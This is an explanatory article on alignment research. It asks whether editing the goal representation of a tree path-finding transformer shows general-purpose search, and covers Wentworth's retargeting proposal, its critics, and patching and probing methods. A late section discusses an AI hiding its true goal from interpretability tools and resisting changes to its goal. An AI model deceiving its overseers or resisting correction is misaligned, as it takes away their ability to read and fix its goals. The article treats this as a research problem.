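# Does Editing the Goal Redirect a Path-Finding Transformer? Retargetability as a Test for General-Purpose Search

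## What are general-purpose search and a path-finding transformer?

A path-finding transformer is a neural network that takes a description of a tree, graph or maze, together with a start and a goal, and outputs a route between them. It has the same basic architecture as large language models but is a tiny fraction of the size, and researchers train it only on route-finding problems so that they can work out what happens inside. The network might use general-purpose search, a single procedure that takes any goal from a wide range and returns a plan for reaching it. Or it might combine local steps and rules of thumb that give correct routes on problems like those in its training data, with no single place where a goal goes in and a plan comes out. The difference matters to an alignment proposal by the researcher John Wentworth, which depends on finding an AI's internal search process and directing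 it toward a goal that people choose.

### Search, heuristics and modules

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a procedure that takes a problem or goal specification, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition leaves open how the procedure finds the plan. Many people he talked to had pictured "babble and prune", which means generating whole candidate plans and discarding the bad ones, but he replies that even textbook search algorithms don't work like that. For example, when A*, a standard algorithm for finding short routes through a network of points, is given Los Angeles and Seattle, it finds routes from Los Angeles to intermediate points such as Sacramento or Portland and chooses which of those subproblems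 to work on next, rather than generating complete routes and grading them.

A* accepts any start and end point. To find a route to Denver instead of Seattle, a traveller changes one input and leaves the rest of the program alone. Wentworth calls this kind of search *retargetable*. A retargetable search procedure can also call itself on subproblems. For example, while planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Wentworth takes this recursion as a reason to expect retargetable search in trained networks, because one reusable procedure takes less space to encode than many specialised ones, and he thinks training favours compact solutions.

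The definition is broad. It does not require solving every problem, which would be computationally infeasible, and it excludes gathering information and carrying out the plan. In a comment under Wentworth's post, Oliver Sourbut called it slightly too broad, because inverting a matrix to fit a line through data also turns a problem into a solution, but without comparing alternatives. He would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that propose options and evaluate them. This is a fair objection to the terminology, but it matters less for retargetability, which anyone can test by changing the goal, whatever they call the algorithm.

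A heuristic is a rule that is quick to apply and often right, but not guaranteed to find the answer. "Go in the direction that shortens the straight-line distance to the destination" is a heuristic for road trips, and it fails where the road has to go around a bay. Wentworth shows how to derive this heuristic by relaxing the problem. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length can guide exploration of the real maze. A* can use this rule and still be search, because it keeps other partial routes to try if the favoured one is blocked. So finding heuristics inside a network is not by itself evidence against search. Wentworth adds that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment and only weakly on the goal, which is why straight-line distance helps with most pairs of cities.

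His proposal requires a search module, which is more specific than search in this broad sense. The module is an identifiable part of the network that does the searching and reads its goal from a separate place. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, explains why the goal would be separate: an algorithm that handles many targets cannot have the target built in, so it must take the target as an input. The post also allows that transformers may instead be "using a giant bag of heuristics" and contain nothing that should be called search. A heuristic-chained planner is a network of roughly that sort. It plans by applying local steps and heuristics one after another, and the term assumes no single search module.

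The steps of a heuristic-chained planner may be perfectly accurate, and some of them may use the goal. The planner differs from a search module in how the goal enters the computation. Putting a new goal in a search module's input slot changes the whole plan. In a heuristic-chained planner, the goal may enter at several points, or enter only some steps, so changing it at one point could redirect part of the computation while the rest still runs for the old goal or for no particular goal. Both kinds of network can output the same correct route on ordinary problems, so accuracy alone will not distinguish them.

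### The path-finding task

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* Task, studied a transformer that finds paths in binary trees. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent; in a binary tree, no node has more than two children. Nodes without children are leaves. A tree with six nodes is enough to show the task:

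```
        4
       / \
      2   5
     / \   \
    1   6   3
```

The root is 4 and the leaves are 1, 6 and 3. Suppose the goal is 6. The prompt lists the edges, then the goal, then the root:

`2→6, 4→5, 5→3, 4→2, 2→1 | 6 : 4`

The correct continuation is 2, then 6. The network outputs one node per run. After it outputs 2, the program appends 2 to the prompt and runs the network again, and it outputs 6. Brinkmann and colleagues used trees of 16 nodes, always chose a leaf as the goal, and shuffled the edge lists in training so that the order of the edges carried no information about the path.

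Most of the difficulty is in the first step. Two edges lead down from 4, one to 2 and one to 5, and neither includes 6. A person with pencil and paper would probably start from the goal. The parent of 6 is 2, and the parent of 2 is 4, so the next node after 4 is 2. Working upward from the goal involves no choices because each node has only one parent. The network has to do the equivalent in a single run, without writing out intermediate steps as language models do in a chain of thought.

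A tree has only one path from the root to any given leaf, so the training answers are the same whichever search algorithm generates them. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correct path which method the transformer used, and have to examine its internal computation to find out.

### Inside the transformer

A transformer receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Brinkmann and colleagues simplified the input by giving each node two tokens, one for when it is the source of an edge and one for when it is the target, so `2→6` consists of the tokens "2" and "→6". Punctuation marks have their own tokens.

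At every token position the network holds a running vector, 128 numbers long in this model. The vector is the residual stream. It begins as a learned code for the token, and each layer then adds something to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the MLP, a small sub-network that processes each position separately. The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only part of the network that moves information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes weights over the positions available to it and adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. This model has six layers with one head each. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with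 the highest logit becomes the next node in the path.

A causal mask restricts attention so that each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. In the tree task, the edge list comes before the goal in the prompt, so the activations (the network's internal values) over the edge list are identical whether the goal is 6 or 3. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works out some partial paths at those positions, and it computes them without reference to the goal. The goal can affect only its own position and later ones.

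The layers also limit how many serial steps the model can take. Information only moves up through them, so each output gets at most six rounds of attention. *Searching for Search* infers that algorithms with many serial steps cannot fit in a transformer, and that a subroutine needed in several layers must be learned separately in each, because layers do not share weights. This weakens Wentworth's argument from recursion for this architecture. Ivan Vendrov made a similar point in a comment on Wentworth's post. The post had shifted him towards expecting algorithms like A* inside networks, but he thought the recursion argument held only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly.

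### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from activations. Brinkmann and colleagues trained one on 8,000 examples to recover an edge, both its source and its target, from the residual stream at one position. After the first layer, the probe reached an F1 score of 1.00 at the target token (F1 penalises both misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect) but only 0.19 at the source token. The score is lower there because the target comes later in the sequence, and the causal mask blocks information from later tokens. Another probe, trained to recover the goal at the path positions, scored 0.03 before the first layer and 1.00 after it.

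Scores like these show only that information is present, because a probe works on recorded activations and never alters a run. The probe would still score 1.00 if the residual stream held a copy of the goal that no later layer used. The probe may also be detecting something that only correlates with its intended target. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that predict "king safety" from the internals of the chess program AlphaZero, which might be responding to the number of pieces on the board because it correlates strongly with king safety.

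Activation patching tests whether the network uses the information. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a procedure in which an experimenter saves the network's activations on one prompt, then runs the network on a similar prompt, overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones, and checks whether the output changes. In the six-node tree, the two prompts could have the same edge list but different goals, 6 and 3. The correct first step is 2 for goal 6 and 5 for goal 3. If activations saved from the goal-6 run change the answer of the goal-3 run from 5 to 2, the network uses something in those activations to choose its step.

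The patched activation may carry something other than the goal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching a component in a late layer also brings in the results of all the earlier layers that fed into it, so a patch near the end of the network may just copy over a finished answer. Patching can also miss a place where the goal is stored. If a network held its goal in two places and either one was enough, overwriting one copy would leave the path unchanged, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use that copy. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore separate two questions. Testing whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour requires copying it from an intact run into a corrupted one, while testing whether it is necessary requires copying from the corrupted run into the intact one.

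The usual yardstick for a patch is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of another:

$$LD(r, r') = \text{Logit}(r) - \text{Logit}(r')$$

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recommend this measure and define the effect of a patch as the difference with the patch minus the difference without it. For example, if node 2 has a logit of 1 and node 5 a logit of 4 in the goal-3 run, the difference is −3. If the patch changes these logits to 4 and 2, the difference becomes +2 and the effect is 5. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They also warn of a false positive. A patch that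 only disrupted the computation and left both nodes with a logit of 1 would raise the difference from −3 to 0 without any redirection. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter check, meant for a whole explanation of how a network does something. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it as randomly swapping activations for others that mean the same thing according to the explanation. Suppose the claim is that a certain head passes on the parent of the goal and nothing else of importance. Then its output on one tree should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree where the goal has the same parent, and performance should survive the swap. Brinkmann and colleagues score the result as a share of recovered loss, where loss is the penalty for poor predictions and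 lower is better:

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{scrubbed} - L_{random}}{L_{model} - L_{random}}$$

$L_{model}$ is the loss of the intact network, $L_{random}$ is the loss of a network that gives every token the same logit, and $L_{scrubbed}$ is the loss after the swaps. For example, if these losses were 0.1, 3.5 and 0.44 respectively, the explanation would recover 90% of the performance.

A high score is good evidence for an explanation, but not proof. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), the post that introduced the method, acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and that it can pass an explanation that leaves out something important. Middling scores are harder to interpret. One of the method's authors later commented under the post that a result around 95% would have suggested an explanation was basically correct, but that the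 team's much lower scores were difficult to make sense of.

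## How would retargeting an internal search align an AI?

Many alignment schemes assume that researchers will have good interpretability tools, which help them work out what a network computes. In August 2022 Wentworth argued that tools good enough for those schemes would make most of the schemes unnecessary. His post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes using the tools to find an AI's search process and give it a different goal, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search".

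### The proposal

The strategy depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI has an internal concept close to something we would want it to pursue. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of humans, and corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction). He relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. If it is true, an AI might learn our concept of a tree, and perhaps of what somebody wants, without anyone deliberately teaching it. The second assumption is that training has produced a general-purpose, retargetable search process inside the AI.

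Given both, researchers would find the activations that encode the chosen concept, find the search process, and connect the two, either by rewiring the network or by setting the search's input. For example, an assistant's search might aim at getting high ratings from users. Researchers would locate the assistant's concept of what the user intends and write it into the place where the search reads its goal. The assistant would keep its knowledge and planning ability, but its plans would now aim at what the user intends.

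The assumption about concepts is nearly trivial for a path-finding transformer, because the possible goals are nodes and each node has its own token. Experiments on these networks therefore mostly test the other assumption, that there is a search process to retarget.

Researchers usually divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing an objective that is safe to pursue. Inner alignment means getting the trained AI to pursue that objective rather than another that scored equally well in training. Suppose every training maze has a lamp over its exit. A network that heads for lamps then scores as well as one that heads for exits, and the two behave differently only in a maze with a lamp somewhere else. Under Wentworth's proposal, it wouldn't matter which of these goals the network had learned, since researchers would overwrite it. He says this "completely and totally eliminates"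 the inner alignment problem.

Retargeting an internal search would align an AI only if everything that shapes the AI's behaviour goes through the goal input. A network with a search process and a separate tendency to turn toward lamps would still turn toward lamps after the goal was edited.

Wentworth also acknowledges that the choice of target remains unsolved, and he would not trust the method on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He expects that researchers would have to retarget repeatedly during training, while the search is only partly formed, because a misaligned AI might otherwise emerge before they intervene. The proposal includes no procedure for making the edit. When a commenter asked about ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model (for example, changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome), Wentworth replied that he had never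 imagined such methods would simply work for retargeting.

### Why training might produce general-purpose search

Wentworth's main argument, adapted from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, is that training tends to find compact solutions. If a network has 1,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), a solution that needs particular values for 200 of them leaves the other 800 free to take any value, while one that needs 600 leaves only 400 free. The more compact solution occupies a larger share of all possible settings, so training is more likely to find it. When the training problems also vary, Wentworth expects this preference for compactness to favour one reusable search procedure.

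In a comment on Wentworth's post about general-purpose search, Ivan Vendrov rejected the compactness argument for present-day training. He attributed large networks' ability to generalise to weight decay, a penalty that keeps the sum of the squared weights small. A small sum is not the same as a short description. For example, a million unrelated weights of 0.001 have a smaller sum of squares (1) than ten weights of 1 (10), but take much longer to write down. He also argued that if training favoured compact solutions, a model like GPT-3 should be compressible to 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, whereas performance drops sharply after compression by a factor of about two.

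Lucius Bushnaq replied that if half the directions in parameter space are free, the solution already occupies a very large region. The free directions may also be combinations of many parameters, in which case nobody can exploit them by deleting individual parameters. I think his reply answers the compression evidence, but it gives no positive reason to think the compact solutions are search algorithms.

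Vendrov's other objection, in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, is that the case for search is much weaker when every candidate program has the same fixed amount of computation. A program that compares many options can be short but slow to run, and a transformer has a limited number of layers in which to run it. But by "search" he means evaluating a set of options and returning the best, which is narrower than Wentworth's definition. He later softened his view in response to Wentworth's point about generating heuristics automatically.

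Thane Ruthenis offered a different argument for search, and Wentworth agreed that his post had left out something important. An agent in the real world keeps meeting situations for which it could not have memorised a response. Where failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure to solve problems in general, whether or not general solutions are compact. But the pressure extends only to the range of problems the agent meets. The tree transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues always had a leaf as its goal, so its training never rewarded the ability to reach a goal halfway up the tree.

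Wentworth uses people as an existence proof for general-purpose search. He lists tasks that one acquaintance took on at work over a couple of years, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and devising April Fools' jokes. Somebody who can do all of these probably has a planning ability that can apply to new goals. It is much less clear that a network trained on a single kind of task would develop one.

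### Does a new goal need new heuristics?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the AIs we should worry about will contain retargetable search. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he also argued that retargeting could fail even in AIs that do.

He started from the premise that an AI cannot compare 10^100 plans if it can perform only 10^15 arithmetic operations. It might compare ten, and then most of the work is coming up with those ten. Imagine a route planner in Los Angeles that has learned to propose ten good roads north because its destination was always Seattle. If researchers change only the part that picks the best proposal, and set it to prefer routes to Denver, the planner will pick the best of ten roads north, none of which is a good route to Denver.

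Wentworth thought that Shah was picturing brute-force search and pointed to A* as a counterexample. Shah answered that A* has the same problem, because "you have to change both the goal specification and the heuristic". To see why, it helps to look at how A* chooses where to explore. It gives each place $n$ that it has reached a score:

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g(n)$ is the distance travelled so far and $h(n)$ is the heuristic's estimate of the distance remaining. A* always continues from the place with the lowest score. It therefore uses the goal both to check whether it has arrived and to compute $h(n)$.

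Suppose a maze has one exit 10 metres due east of the start and another 10 metres due west. Junction A is 3 metres east of the start, junction B is 3 metres west, and the heuristic is straight-line distance.

| Junction | Walked so far | Estimate to east exit | Score for east exit | Estimate to west exit | Score for west exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| B | 3 | 13 | 16 | 7 | 10 |

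If someone changes the arrival test from the east exit to the west exit but leaves the heuristic alone, the program still uses the scores for the east exit, so it examines A first and starts in the wrong direction. If the winding corridor from B to the west exit is 15 metres long, the whole walk is 18 metres. Under the old heuristic, the west exit has a score of 18 + 20 = 38, and A* examines every junction with a lower score before it gets there. Updating the heuristic lowers the exit's score to 18.

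In this example, the outdated heuristic only slows the search. A* still finds the shortest route, because straight-line distance to any fixed point can't change by more than the distance walked. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the same wasted computation could lead to a wrong answer.

Wentworth replied that relaxation produces a suitable heuristic for whatever the goal happens to be. For a maze with its walls ignored, the estimate from a junction at $(x_n, y_n)$ to a goal at $(x_G, y_G)$ is the straight-line distance:

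$$h(n) = \sqrt{(x_n - x_G)^2 + (y_n - y_G)^2}$$

The formula takes the goal's coordinates as inputs, so replacing the east exit's coordinates with the west exit's is enough to change the estimates for A and B from 7 and 13 to 13 and 7. The estimate is never too high, because removing walls can't lengthen a route, and A* needs this property to guarantee the shortest route. Wentworth expects trained systems to contain general methods like this, along with some fixed heuristics that suit the environment whatever the goal is.

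This answers Shah's claim as far as A* is concerned, because when the heuristic is computed from the same goal variable as the arrival test, one edit changes both. But a network could equally have stored the estimates for one particular goal, like a table with 7 written next to A and 13 next to B, and the edit would not change that table. Shah asked why training wouldn't build in such goal-specific shortcuts if the search only ever served one goal. The maze example shows that a general method exists, but it doesn't show which method training selects.

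The reply also leaves open how a system would know what to relax. Leon Lang, commenting under the post on general-purpose search, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, since following it already requires a good way of breaking the problem into constraints. The walls are an obvious candidate in a maze, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be when moderating an online debate. Even where relaxation applies, it can give a poor guide. The straight-line estimate from junction B was 7 metres, but the real distance was 15.

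### Specialised heuristics and the chess engine

In the comments under the retargeting post, Mark Xu raised an objection about how much performance an AI would lose if its search were retargeted. His example was the chess engine Stockfish, which combines retargetable search with heuristics that estimate whether a move is likely to win the game. If Stockfish were told to maximise the most pawns it has at any point in a game, those heuristics would no longer be the right guide. Its endgame tables, which store the results of perfect play for positions with few pieces left, would have to be recomputed for the new goal.

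A player starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so the example makes more sense if the goal is to keep as many pawns as possible until move 40. The search could still look ahead through legal moves, but it would play that game far worse than Stockfish plays chess. Xu thought that finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably require a separate learning process, and that such heuristics might not exist.

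Wentworth counted stored solutions among the tricks that help general-purpose search, reasoning that the same subproblems come up under many goals. For example, a stored route from Los Angeles to Sacramento helps with trips to both Seattle and Portland. This reasoning doesn't apply to an endgame table, because each entry assumes that the goal is to win.

Xu suspects that the advantage of specialisation is very large, and he uses sorting as an illustration. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders, so shuffling them at random until they are in order takes millions of attempts on average, while quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, needs a few dozen comparisons. But quicksort is itself retargetable, because it takes the rule for comparing two items as an input and sorts names alphabetically or in reverse equally fast. The illustration shows that exploiting a problem's structure brings enormous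 gains, but the structure in this case does not depend on the goal, so Stockfish is a better example for Xu's purpose.

Another commenter accepted that most tasks favour specialisation but replied that AIs that specialised would lack the general abilities that make AI dangerous. Xu answered that humans are general and still vastly better at some things than others. He expects the same of AIs, so a retargeted AI could be much worse at serving human values than at what it was trained to do. He compared the gap to the one between support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, and modern deep learning. The commenter thought that pursuing human values inefficiently would be good enough if researchers could retarget all the relevant AIs and competition was mild.

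One commenter suggested that an AI able to plan for unfamiliar problems must already have some way to find new heuristics through deliberate exploration. If so, a retargeted system could learn heuristics for its new goal, but until it did, it would act on those made for its old goal.

### Which search should researchers retarget?

Shah and Wentworth disagreed partly because they were picturing different kinds of AI. Shah had pictured an AI that is itself an A* search with one permanent goal, while Wentworth had in mind an AI that repeatedly calls a search subroutine, with a new subproblem each time.

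Shah found retargeting harder to understand in Wentworth's version, because if the goal changes with every call to the search, some other part of the AI must be choosing the goals. He asked whether the proposal was to replace that part with a fixed concept. He thought this would be a bad plan if it crippled the AI. If it didn't, he asked why training hadn't already put a fixed concept of reward there.

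Wentworth's answer was to retarget only the outermost call and let the search set its own subgoals. In the road-trip example, changing the outermost destination from Seattle to Denver gives a new trip. Changing every destination to Denver would break the planner, because each request for a route to an intermediate town would return a route to Denver. Another commenter raised a similar worry about searches for facts. If researchers point an AI's search for whether a friend is at a café or at the cinema at an alignment target, the AI may settle on the answer that suits the target instead of the true one.

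Shah agreed that a trained system could have this architecture and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, though he still expected real systems to rely on search much less. The outermost call may be hard to identify in a transformer because the layers do not share a single subroutine. Researchers would have to work out which layers plan the whole route and which deal with parts of it.

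Shah also expected that no one could easily retarget an adult human, even with a complete understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth expected that it would basically work, but that the result would be quite different from a human, someone who pursued only a single target and its subgoals. He added that most people spend most of their time acting "out of cache", without using their retargetable search much. This seems to me a significant concession, because if an AI also acts mostly from stored habits, editing its search goal might change only the small part of its behaviour that it plans, unless the edited search came to override the habits.

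### Does the concept pick out what we mean?

Even a perfectly retargetable search needs the right concept in its goal input. Wentworth thinks researchers will probably have to compose a description in the AI's internal language rather than select a ready-made concept. He guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" will be easier to express than "human values", and that researchers will have to find out by experiment.

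The natural abstraction hypothesis could be true and still not help with a particular AI. A LessWrong commenter made this point with the history of physics. Temperature, pressure and entropy are about as natural as concepts get, yet nobody in 1600 had a correct formal version of any of them. Retargeting depends on whether the particular AI has the concept researchers need, in a form precise enough to use as a target.

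A concept may also fit every familiar case and fail in new ones. "What the user intends" and "what the user would approve of afterwards" usually pick out the same actions, but they differ when an AI can talk the user into approving of something. A commenter who favours a related plan for AIs with hand-built search gave two reasons to expect such edge cases. The AI's concepts shift as it keeps learning, and it may consider inventive plans that would take the world outside the circumstances in which the concept formed. Search makes this worse because a planner looking for the highest-scoring plan will tend to find the places where the concept differs from what we mean.

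Wentworth's reply is to choose a target that fails gracefully, such as corrigibility, and to want an AI competent enough that its concepts survive changes in how it understands the world. The competence requirement is in some tension with his view that the method is more suitable for moderately intelligent systems, because their concepts are less likely to survive such changes. He prefers those systems because a mistake with a superintelligence would be irreversible.

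### Could an AI hide its goal?

One commenter objected that a deceptive AI would try to obscure its goals, so the proposal needs either tools that no AI can fool or a way to deal with deception first. Researchers might find a goal representation that looks harmless, edit it, and leave the real one untouched. Even without deception, an AI's intentions may be unusually hard to read. Researchers can learn how a network represents dogs by showing it pictures of dogs and seeing which neurons respond, but they have no equivalent pictures of the network's own plans.

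The reply was to run the interpretability tools continuously from the start of training. This would be expensive, but researchers could then see a goal as soon as it formed, before the AI could conceal it. A third commenter argued that if researchers installed a good goal early, the AI would later defend it, because an AI that can resist changes to its goal will do so whatever the goal is.

These replies are reasonable, but they require researchers to make the edit early in training, when the AI may not yet have learned the concept they want to install. The commenter who raised the edge cases also listed this as an open problem, and suggested that a good sandbox (an isolated environment where the AI can do no harm) might keep everyone safe in the meantime. The sandbox would have to contain the AI until it understood human intentions well enough for researchers to use that concept as a target,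 and an AI with that much understanding may also be able to deceive the people studying it.

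## What result of a goal edit would count as evidence of search?

To try the central step of Wentworth's proposal on a path-finding network, researchers first look for the goal representation, the activations that encode the network's goal. Then they make a goal edit, changing those activations to encode a new goal while leaving the prompt alone. If the network has a search module that reads its goal from those activations, the route should now lead to the new goal. But a changed route doesn't show that the network has a search module, because programs that don't search can also be redirected.

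### Four machines on one map

Imagine a map with seven places, where every road runs both ways and every trip starts at S:

```
          S
        /   \
       A     B
      / \   / \
     C   D E   F
```

Four machines have trained on routes to C, E and F, but never to D. When the goal is F, all four give the correct route, S–B–F.

One machine is a backward breadth-first search. It starts at the goal, finds every place one road away, then every place two roads away, and so on until it reaches S. For goal D it reaches A, then C and S, and outputs S–A–D. It uses only the map and the goal, so it finds this path even though D was never a goal in training.

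Another machine is a lookup table. For each of the three training goals, it stores the next step from each of the six other places, which makes 18 entries. The entry for a traveller at S going to C is A. The table has no entries for D as a goal.

There is also a forward search that works like A* but uses stored estimates of the distance to each training goal. It can examine only three places, including the start, before it has to answer. When the goal is C, the estimates lead it through S and A to C, so it finds the goal within the limit. When the goal is D, it has no estimates and uses those for F instead, so it examines S, B and F and reaches its limit without finding D.

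The last machine follows rules that ignore the goal. It never turns back, and at each fork it takes the road to the letter that comes later in the alphabet. These rules happen to lead it to F. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues, 2023) sets out a plan for studying transformers that solve mazes. In a comment, one of the team imagined a similar failure, in which a network learns to go to the top right corner because the target happened to be there during training.

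| Machine | Goal F | Goal edited to C | Goal edited to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward breadth-first search | S–B–F | S–A–C | S–A–D |
| Lookup table | S–B–F | S–A–C | no entry |
| Search with stored heuristics | S–B–F | S–A–C | runs out of time |
| Rules that ignore the goal | S–B–F | S–B–F | S–B–F |

Changing the goal to C exposes the rules that ignore the goal, but the lookup table and the breadth-first search both pass. Redirection to a familiar goal is therefore not enough to prove search. Changing the goal to D does distinguish the lookup table from the breadth-first search. tilmanr and colleagues use similar reasoning when they propose testing their networks on unfamiliar mazes, since a network that has learned to search should cope better with change than one that relies on memorised solutions.

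A literal lookup table can't realistically explain a network that gets a new map every time, because even a single 16-node tree shape can be labelled with 16 different labels in more than 160 billion distinct ways. But the network could still have memorised fragments of the problem, and tilmanr and colleagues expect some mechanisms to fall on a continuum between heuristics and search. An untrained goal is also harder to define for such a network, because every label has probably been the goal on some map. The tree transformer's goals in training were always leaves, so researchers could try a node partway up the tree.

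### Why a failed edit does not rule out search

The search with stored heuristics also fails on D, even though it explores routes and would find D if it could examine all seven places. The edit changes the goal but not the stored estimates, and Stockfish would have the same problem with a new objective. If the search had computed its estimates from the goal's position, as in Wentworth's relaxation method, the edit would have updated them too.

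A smaller map can distinguish this machine from the lookup table. If the only places are S, A and D in a row, the search finds D within its limit of three, while the table still has no entry for it. Researchers can also test a trained transformer on smaller maps, since they can't give it more layers. If it fails to reach goals it wasn't trained on only when the maps are large, it may be searching and running out of layers.

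An edit can also fail because it misses a second copy of the goal. Suppose the search with stored heuristics uses one copy to choose its estimates and another to check whether it has arrived. If researchers change only the second copy from F to C, the search still follows the estimates for F, examines S, B and F, and never reaches C. If they change only the first copy, the search reaches C but doesn't identify it as the goal. Either result alone would suggest that the network can't be retargeted, although changing both copies gives S–A–C. Heimersheim and Nanda call this structure an AND gate, because a patch that supplies only one of two necessary parts has no effect.

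They also warn about backup components, which become active when another component stops working normally. In one set of experiments they cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If a similar backup in a path-finding network read an unedited copy of the goal, an edit that removed 3 points of support for the old step would reduce that step's logit by only 0.9.

*Searching for Search* makes the more general point that an experiment with a negative result has often tested something narrower than the hypothesis of interest. A failed edit shows only that this change, in this place, didn't redirect the network. The goal may be somewhere else or in a different form.

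### Interchange interventions

Researchers also need to decide what to write into the goal representation. A standard answer comes from work on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple algorithm faithfully describes what a network computes. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use interchange interventions, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Geiger and others. In this form of activation patching, researchers copy the activations at one location from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm to predict the network's output, then check whether the two outputs agree.

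Their example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds *x* and *y*, stores the sum at a certain location, and then adds *z*. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the stored sum from the source run into the base run should make the network output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 15 would mean the location held the whole answer for the source input, and an output of 6 would mean the copying had no effect.

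For a goal edit, the prediction is:

$$N^{G \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{Route}(\text{map}_b, \text{goal}_s)$$

The left side is the network's output on base input $b$ when the activations at location $G$ come from source input $s$. The right side is the correct route on the base map to the source goal.

A patch may carry a finished answer instead of a goal, and giving the two inputs different maps helps distinguish these cases. Suppose the base input is the seven-place map with goal F, and the source input is a map where the goal, D, is right next to S. If the patch carries only the goal, the first step should be A, because the route to D on the base map starts with A. If it carries the answer from the source run, the first step will be D, and if it has no effect, the first step will still be B. If both inputs had the same map, a copied goal and a copied answer would both give A.

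*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to score the results called interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A network can score badly on this measure and still give the correct output for every ordinary input. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes one with perfect accuracy on its task that does not always match the proposed algorithm after a swap.

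### Five criteria

The four machines and the work on interventions suggest five criteria for a convincing goal edit. The list is this reference's synthesis, not an established standard, though published work supports parts of it.

1. The edit works for goals that the network never trained on.
2. Every component that affects the path follows the new goal.
3. The whole path changes, not only the next step.
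4. The edited run matches a run in which the new goal was really in the prompt.
5. Researchers make the edit in one identifiable place.

Untrained goals matter because a network could handle the trained ones with a lookup table instead of search. An edit that fails on untrained goals may still be useful, for example for switching a network between familiar goals, but Wentworth's proposal would often require a goal that the AI has never pursued.

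The requirement that every component follow the goal should exempt components that only process the map. *Searching for Search* allows that a search could do much of its work before it refers to the target, and a component that lists the roads out of A need not change when the goal does. The exemption should not cover a component that favours B over A regardless of the goal, because, like the tendency to turn toward lamps, it would survive the edit and still influence the route.

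The whole path matters because a network can get the first step right by accident. Unlike the lookup table in the example, a trained network always outputs something, even for a goal it has never seen. If it represents D and C similarly, it might treat D as C and output S–A–C. Someone who checked only the first step would count this as a success. Researchers also have to repeat the edit each time the network runs, because the old goal is still in the prompt and the network would otherwise use it for the next step.

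Comparing the edited run with one where the new goal is in the prompt helps to distinguish a bad edit from a limited network. The search with stored heuristics fails to reach D after an edit, but it fails in exactly the same way when D is in the prompt, so the fault is in the planner. If a network reaches D when D is in the prompt but not after an edit, the edit was probably incomplete.

The comparison should cover the activations after the edit as well as the route, because an edit can produce the right output in the wrong way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction in the space of activations. To see the problem, imagine an activation that consists of two numbers:

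- The first is 1 when the goal is F and −1 when the goal is C, but no later layer uses it.
- The second is 0 for both goals, but a later layer would choose A if it ever became negative.

Researchers who think the sum of the two numbers encodes the goal would change the sum from 1 to −1 by subtracting 1 from each number. That turns (1, 0) into (0, −1), and the network chooses A. The edit seems to have worked, but only because it changed the second number, which never varies in ordinary runs. Copying both numbers from a real run with goal C would have given (−1, 0) and left the network's choice unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found directions that appear to work like this in language models, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

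In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common intervention methods and found that all of them moved activations away from naturally occurring values. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate hidden pathways or change behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. They point out that whether it matters depends on the claim being tested. The claim here is about how the network normally plans, so a hidden pathway would undermine it.

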